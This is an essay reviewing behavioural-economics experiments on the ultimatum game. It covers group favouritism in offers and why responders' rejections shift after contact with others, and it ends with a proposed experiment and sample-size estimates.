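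Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because ultimatum offers were already close to half and few people offer more than that. Also, reminding proposers that outsiders can reject an offer shows them that prejudice could cost them money, but it doesn't make them less prejudiced.

The remaining 1.7 points are hard to explain as strategy. Responders demanded slightly less from their own group, so a selfish proposer who knew this would have offered insiders slightly less than outsiders. Proposers instead offered insiders more, perhaps out of generosity or because they expected their own group to be more demanding than it was.

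Mistaken expectations can also create a bias that is absent from the dictator game. *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* summarises a 2001 study by Fershtman and Gneezy, in which Ashkenazic and Eastern Jews in Israel played trust, dictator and ultimatum games. Dictators showed no taste for discrimination, and Fershtman and Gneezy attributed the discrimination they did find to false stereotypes about how the other group would behave. Fear of rejection therefore reduces bias only if proposers expect both groups to refuse about equally often. Proposers who think one group will accept anything have a reason to offer it less, even if they don't dislike its members.

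In most of the smaller experiments, proposers offered more to their own group. The men in the maze experiment made hypothetical offers of 41% to their own group and 34% to the other. Robert and Carnevale found that proposers offered an equal share more often to members of their own class. In Chaserant's 71 pairs, however, offers averaged 39% and didn't depend significantly on either player's group.

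Favouritism towards compatriots may differ between countries. In 2007, Chuah and colleagues had Malaysian and British players bargain with compatriots and with each other. Malaysians offered more to other Malaysians than to the British, while British offers did not depend on the responder's nationality. An average of Malaysian offers would therefore be misleading without the responders' nationality. In a 2009 follow-up, the same team also measured players' attitudes.

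The Egyptian and German pairings described earlier don't show a general preference for compatriots either, and some results show a preference for foreigners. Chaserant cites an experiment by Buchan, Johnson and Croson with the investment game, in which one player sends money, the amount grows, and the other player can return some of it. American students trusted other Americans more than foreigners, Chinese students tended to favour foreigners, and Japanese and Korean students made no distinction. Players in that game send money expecting some of it back, so the Chinese students may have thought foreigners more reliable rather than more deserving.

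## Why do individuals' rejections change after contact with others in their group?

If people change what they reject after talking with others, but answer alone, they must have learned something, come to feel differently about the proposer, or begun to expect support. A voting rule or an insistent member can't explain the change.

The most direct test would record which offers people reject before and after they meet, but such experiments seem to be rare. Ghorab's thesis comes close, but an algorithm adjusted the offers to people's answers, so they didn't face the same offers before and after working in pairs. Robert and Carnevale found that group discussion had a lasting effect, but they measured it only for proposers. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that vary one thing that contact might change, such as what responders know about other people's offers.

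### A different idea of what is normal

People who talk about the game may change their minds about what a normal offer is. Suppose a responder expects an offer of e and resents each point of shortfall with weight d. Accepting an offer x below e is then worth x − d(e − x). Rejecting is worth zero, if we assume that depriving the proposer of the money settles the grievance. The responder accepts when

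x ≥ de/(1 + d).

Suppose two responders both have d = 3 and are offered 30%. The one who expects 25% gets more than expected and accepts. For the one who expects 45%, the offer is 15 points too low, so accepting is worth 30 − 3 × 15 = −15, and this responder rejects. The lowest offers they would accept are about 19% and 34%, respectively. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, two people with the same dislike of being behind must give the same answer, because both would end up 40 points behind the proposer.

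A higher expectation leads to more rejections only if responders blame the proposer for falling short of it. If the second responder only minded missing out on money, accepting would be better, because rejecting would increase the shortfall from 15 points to 45.

*Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested a similar distinction. Responders who care about their standing among other responders should accept every positive offer, because rejecting puts them further behind, but those who feel entitled to the same treatment as others may reject an offer below the norm.

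In the experiment, 228 people played five rounds, dividing $30 with a new partner each time. Some responders learned the round's average offer before they saw their own. Some knew the stake, while others knew only that it was either $30 or a smaller sum.

| What responders knew | Mean offer | Equal splits | Most profitable offer | Share of all offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the stake nor the average offer | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
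| The stake | 36% | 25% | 33% | 10% |
| The average offer | 34% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
| Both | 42% | 43% | 50% | 16% |

(The last column averages the published rates for the five rounds. The most profitable offer is the best of $5, $10 and $15, the only offers common enough to compare.)

The last column understates the effect on responders. When responders knew the stake, also knowing the average offer made them about 12 percentage points more likely to reject an offer of a given size. But proposers offered about $1.70 more in that case, and each extra dollar lowered the chance of rejection by nearly 4 points. The higher offers cancelled out about half of the increase, leaving a gap of 6 points between the second and fourth rows. Differences in the overall rejection rate weren't significant in any round.

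The effect is easier to see for offers of $10, a third of the stake. The published earnings imply that responders who knew only the stake accepted about 94% of these offers. Responders who also knew the average can't have accepted more than 75%, because otherwise offering $10 would have earned proposers more than offering $15.

These results count against the idea that responders simply want to rank well among other responders. They fit the idea that learning an average makes people more aware of a norm, but the effect apparently took time to develop. In the first round, proposers offered about 39% whether or not responders would learn the average, and responders rejected about 15% of offers in both cases. With fewer than 30 pairs in each version, a moderate effect could easily go undetected in one round. But offers also began to diverge only later, falling to 34% where responders knew only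 the stake and rising to 42% where they also knew the average.

Learning a few other people's offers may influence responders less than learning the average offer. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that earlier experiments, which showed responders one other offer, found only modest effects. In one of them, by Knez and Camerer, two responders each saw what the proposer had offered the other. Knight (2012) reports in *Fairness or anger in Ultimatum Game rejections?* that about half of the responders compared the offers, and that they generally rejected more often when theirs was smaller. Someone who talks to two or three others learns more than a single offer would show, but less than the average would.

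### Changing the same person's expectations

Bohnet and Zeckhauser compared different people, whereas Vavra, Chang and Sanfey (2018), in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, changed what the same people expected. Their 62 participants, mostly young women in the Netherlands, responded to 180 offers from a stake of €20, which they believed came from four groups of proposers. Before every five rounds, they saw a chart of what the next group had supposedly offered in an earlier experiment. Two of the charts had a high average offer and two had a low one. In each pair, the offers were close together in one chart and spread out in the other.

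Expecting higher offers led people to reject more of them. In the fitted model, the odds of accepting a given offer were about a sixth as high when the chart showed a high average as when it showed a low one. An offer that someone would accept half the time after seeing the low average would be accepted only about 15% of the time after the high one. Each extra euro offered multiplied the odds of acceptance by more than seven, so seeing the high average instead of the low one had about the same effect as cutting the offer by 90 cents, or 4 to 5% of the stake.

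A wide spread of offers had a different effect, making responders enforce their threshold less strictly and accept more of the very low offers. This effect was clear only when the average offer was high. One plausible reason is that a €3 offer looks less like a deliberate insult if some people in the group regularly make such offers.

The spread might also help explain Bohnet and Zeckhauser's results. Before they saw any charts, the Dutch participants expected an average offer of 42.5%. If the American responders expected something similar, an average of about 40% wouldn't have raised their expectations, but it could have made them surer of what was normal and therefore stricter about offers below it. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

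Half of the participants (31 of 62) clearly changed their answers depending on the charts, seven accepted everything, and the other 24 gave answers consistent with a fixed dislike of inequality. The test for a reaction was strict, so some of those 24 may also have reacted slightly. The charts had less effect on people who had expected high offers from the start.

The experiment's conditions probably made it easier for expectations to change rejections. Every offer appeared on the chart with an arrow pointing to it, which encouraged people to compare. Only one of the 180 rounds counted for payment, so refusing €5 cost less than 3 cents on average. Participants also never met, so the experiment shows that information can change the same person's rejections, but not how much of that information people pick up in conversation.

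People also judge an offer by what the proposer usually offers. Knight told 51 British students each proposer's most common offer, then showed them an offer of £1 to £4 out of £8. The students accepted £2 more often from proposers who usually offered little than from those who usually offered more, but the usual offer made no clear difference for the other amounts. Students also took longest over £2, about 1.3 seconds compared with 1.0 for £4, which suggests that context matters most when an offer is hard to judge. However, the proposers were invented, and only a quarter of the students received any of their winnings.

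Contact that changes expectations can make people stricter or more lenient. Rejections should rise if a responder discovers that others usually get half, and fall if others usually get a quarter. Bohnet and Zeckhauser used a large stake partly so that the equal split would be higher than most offers, and they predicted the opposite result when the norm is lower. They also cite an experiment by Harrison and McCabe in which offers fell over time after players learned the full range of each other's strategies.

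### Knowing the other player

Contact may also matter because the proposer is no longer a stranger. Familiarity could make a responder more forgiving, because a low offer from someone known to be poor looks less greedy. It could also make the responder stricter, because the two will deal with each other again and accepting a low offer might invite another. Both effects can occur without a shared identity.

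Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018), in *Know your neighbor*, ran the game with 632 heads of household in 35 small villages in Sierra Leone. Villages had about 220 people on average, so most players knew one another. The researchers paired players at random to divide about a day's wages and varied whose names they revealed.

| Who learned the other player's name | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
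|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 129 | 36% | 1 |
| Only the proposer | 60 | 41% | 0 |
| Only the responder | 63 | 36% | 2 |
| Both | 62 | 39% | 5 |

(The offers allow for differences between villages and between the players.)

Proposers offered about 5 percentage points more when only they learned the other player's name (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10). They offered no more than usual when only the responder would learn their name, so fear for their own reputation doesn't seem to explain the increase. They may have felt more generous towards someone they knew, or had a better idea of what that person would refuse. When both players learned each other's names, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

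Sircar and colleagues judged eight rejections too few to analyse. Still, seven of the eight came from the 125 responders who knew who had made the offer, and only one from the 189 who didn't. If knowing the name made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This is at best a hint that familiarity makes responders more likely to reject offers, because someone could have picked this comparison from several after seeing the data, and low offers were most common in the pairs where both players knew the names.

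Familiarity doesn't always make people more likely to reject low offers. Sircar and colleagues cite an experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues in a Spanish Roma community, where responders often accepted offers of nothing out of solidarity. To measure how familiarity affects rejections, an experimenter would need to give responders the same low offers from people they know and from strangers.

### Advice from earlier players

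People also tell one another what to do. Schotter and Sopher (2007), in *Advice and behavior in intergenerational ultimatum games*, studied this with a chain of players. Each person played, then left the game and could advise their successor in the same role. A newcomer could therefore learn how to play from someone with no connection to the current proposer.

The working paper *Creating Culture in the Lab* explains how such advice could sustain almost any division. Suppose proposers offer 40% because they believe that responders will refuse anything less. The belief will persist if responders do refuse lower offers, or if nobody makes a lower offer to test it. Offering 40% and refusing anything less is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, as in the earlier example of a responder who planned to refuse anything under five coins. Advice can pass both strategies to newcomers, who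 follow them without having worked them out themselves. Another chain of players could start with a different belief and settle on 25%.

Schotter and Sopher's experiment supports part of this account, because advice helped players to establish a convention. *Conventional Behavior and Bargaining* (Schotter, 2023) reports that players giving advice rarely used fairness to justify offers but did use it to justify rejections. This suggests that it may matter who gives the advice, since former responders may pass on reasons to feel wronged by a low offer, while former proposers may mainly pass on a guess about what others will accept.

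Advice can raise or lower rejections, depending on what it recommends. Its effect is hard to separate from that of expectations, because "refuse anything under 40%" also implies that better offers are common. Researchers could isolate the effect of advice by giving two sets of responders the same figures on past offers but opposite recommendations.

### Practice without any contact

Responders' decisions change even when they only play more rounds. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with different partners, as they did in the four-city experiment. With experience, responders accepted high offers more often and rejected low offers more often. So practice could explain some of the change in an experiment that measured people's decisions before and after a discussion.

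Like the 100-round experiment described at the start, this pattern suggests that confusion doesn't explain why people reject low offers.

Cooper and Dutcher also found that a responder was less likely to accept an offer if the previous one had been larger. For example, an offer of 30% would seem worse after one of 45% than after one of 25%, as in the model of expectations. But a change in the expected average can't explain why responders both reject more low offers and accept more high ones, because it should make them either stricter or more lenient about all offers.

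Responders' rejections may change because they get a better sense of the range of offers. Vavra and colleagues found that responders drew a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable offers when they expected little variation. New players may be unsure what to expect, then become more consistent as they see that most offers are similar. Answering less carelessly would also make them more consistent. Cooper and Dutcher compared several theories and concluded that models of reciprocity, in which people repay kind and unkind treatment, fit better than models of gradual learning or of fixed preferences about who gets what.

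### The prospect of acting together

A responder who has met others in the group may expect them to join in a protest. This expectation shouldn't matter in the usual game, where each responder can punish their own proposer without help, but it can matter when several people face the same proposer and one person's refusal isn't enough to punish the proposer.

Gordon and Puurtinen studied this in the Finnish experiment described earlier, in which responders kept their own shares even when they blocked a proposer. Each of the three responders could pay up to 10 points per round to help block the proposer, and lost the points they paid whether or not the block succeeded. They saw whether it had succeeded but not what the others had paid. Proposers made fairer offers when blocking was easier, so responders in the easy version had less to object to, which made responses difficult to compare between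 versions.

| | Easy to block | Medium | Hard to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that included any payment to block | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The same, when the proposer kept 60 to 70 points out of 100 | 54% | 50% | 40% |
| The same, when the proposer kept 20 to 30 points | 22% | 11% | 15% |
| Average payment by those who paid | 3.8 points | 7.3 points | 8.2 points |

Overall, responders tried to block about equally often in all three versions. But when a proposer kept 60 points or more, responders were less tolerant if blocking was easy. In the hard version, they became more accepting of unequal offers as the game went on. They blocked a proposer only five times in the entire experiment, so they may have given up on improving their treatment.

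These results fit the idea that people tolerate more inequality when they can't do much about it, but they are weak evidence that support from others makes people bolder. In the easy version, one determined responder could often block the proposer alone. Blocking was also cheaper and more likely to work, and either advantage would encourage it even without solidarity. The lower cost would also help explain why responders in the easy version paid to block 22% of nearly equal offers, though that rate wasn't significantly different from the others.

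The comparison for greedy offers also involves fewer people than responses. In the easy version, it includes 147 responses to 49 offers, but the same groups of responders played together throughout, so a few particularly strict groups could strongly influence the percentages.

When responders can act together, they should reject more often if others seem ready to join and less often if the effort looks hopeless. To separate the effect of solidarity from that of a lower price, researchers could keep the cost and effect of each payment the same but vary whether responders know that the others intend to pay.

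### Time to cool down

Contact takes time, and Grimm and Mengel found that a delay alone can lower rejections. Knight describes an experiment by Sutter, Kocher and Strauss in which time pressure increased rejections, although the difference disappeared as players gained experience. With more time, the responder's anger may fade, or the responder may think about the money.

Individual differences fit the second possibility. People who score higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition, are more likely to accept unfair offers, according to *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. But people who reflect more may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that making someone reflect would change their answer.

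If responders receive an insulting offer, talk for ten minutes and then accept it, the delay alone may explain their decision. Testing this would require a control group that waits just as long alone. Even that comparison may be imperfect, because people waiting alone may keep thinking about the insult, while those who are talking may be distracted from it or encourage one another's anger.

A delay can calm people down only if they already have something to be angry about. Bohnet and Zeckhauser told responders the average offer before they saw their own, so cooling down can't explain the difference. It also can't explain changes in the minimum acceptable offers that people state before receiving any offer.

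### An experiment that could tell these apart

The table shows how each explanation could reveal itself in an experiment where responders have contact with others but still decide alone.

| Explanation | Effect on rejections | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed expectations | More if others receive higher offers than expected, fewer if they receive lower ones | The same figures on paper have the same effect as a conversation, even on responses to strangers |
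| Familiarity | Either | The change is limited to offers from people the responder has met |
| Advice | Either, depending on the advice | Responders with the same information but opposite advice move apart |
| Practice | More for low offers, fewer for high ones | People who play as many rounds without contact change just as much |
| Acting together | More if others seem willing to join, fewer if they don't | The change disappears when each responder faces a separate proposer |
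| Delay | Fewer | Waiting alone after the offer has the same effect |

More than one of these mechanisms could operate in the same conversation, and their effects could cancel out. For example, a discussion might raise a responder's expectations but also give them time to calm down. Contact could therefore have an effect even if a study found no average change in rejections.

In one useful experiment, researchers could ask participants which offers from a stranger they would accept, then randomly assign them to discuss the game, discuss something else, read figures on other people's offers, or do none of these. Participants would then answer the same question again. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of information from that of conversation, and the group that did none of these things would show how much people change merely by answering twice. Testing the effects of delay and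 familiarity would require additional groups that respond to real offers, some from people they had met.

Measuring everyone twice would also make small effects easier to detect. Suppose that minimum acceptable offers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and that people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7. Researchers would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the 5% level, which is about the size of the effect of the Dutch charts. They would need about 220 if they measured people only afterwards. If people talk in threes and influence one another enough for their changes to correlate at 0.3, the number rises from 130 to about 210.
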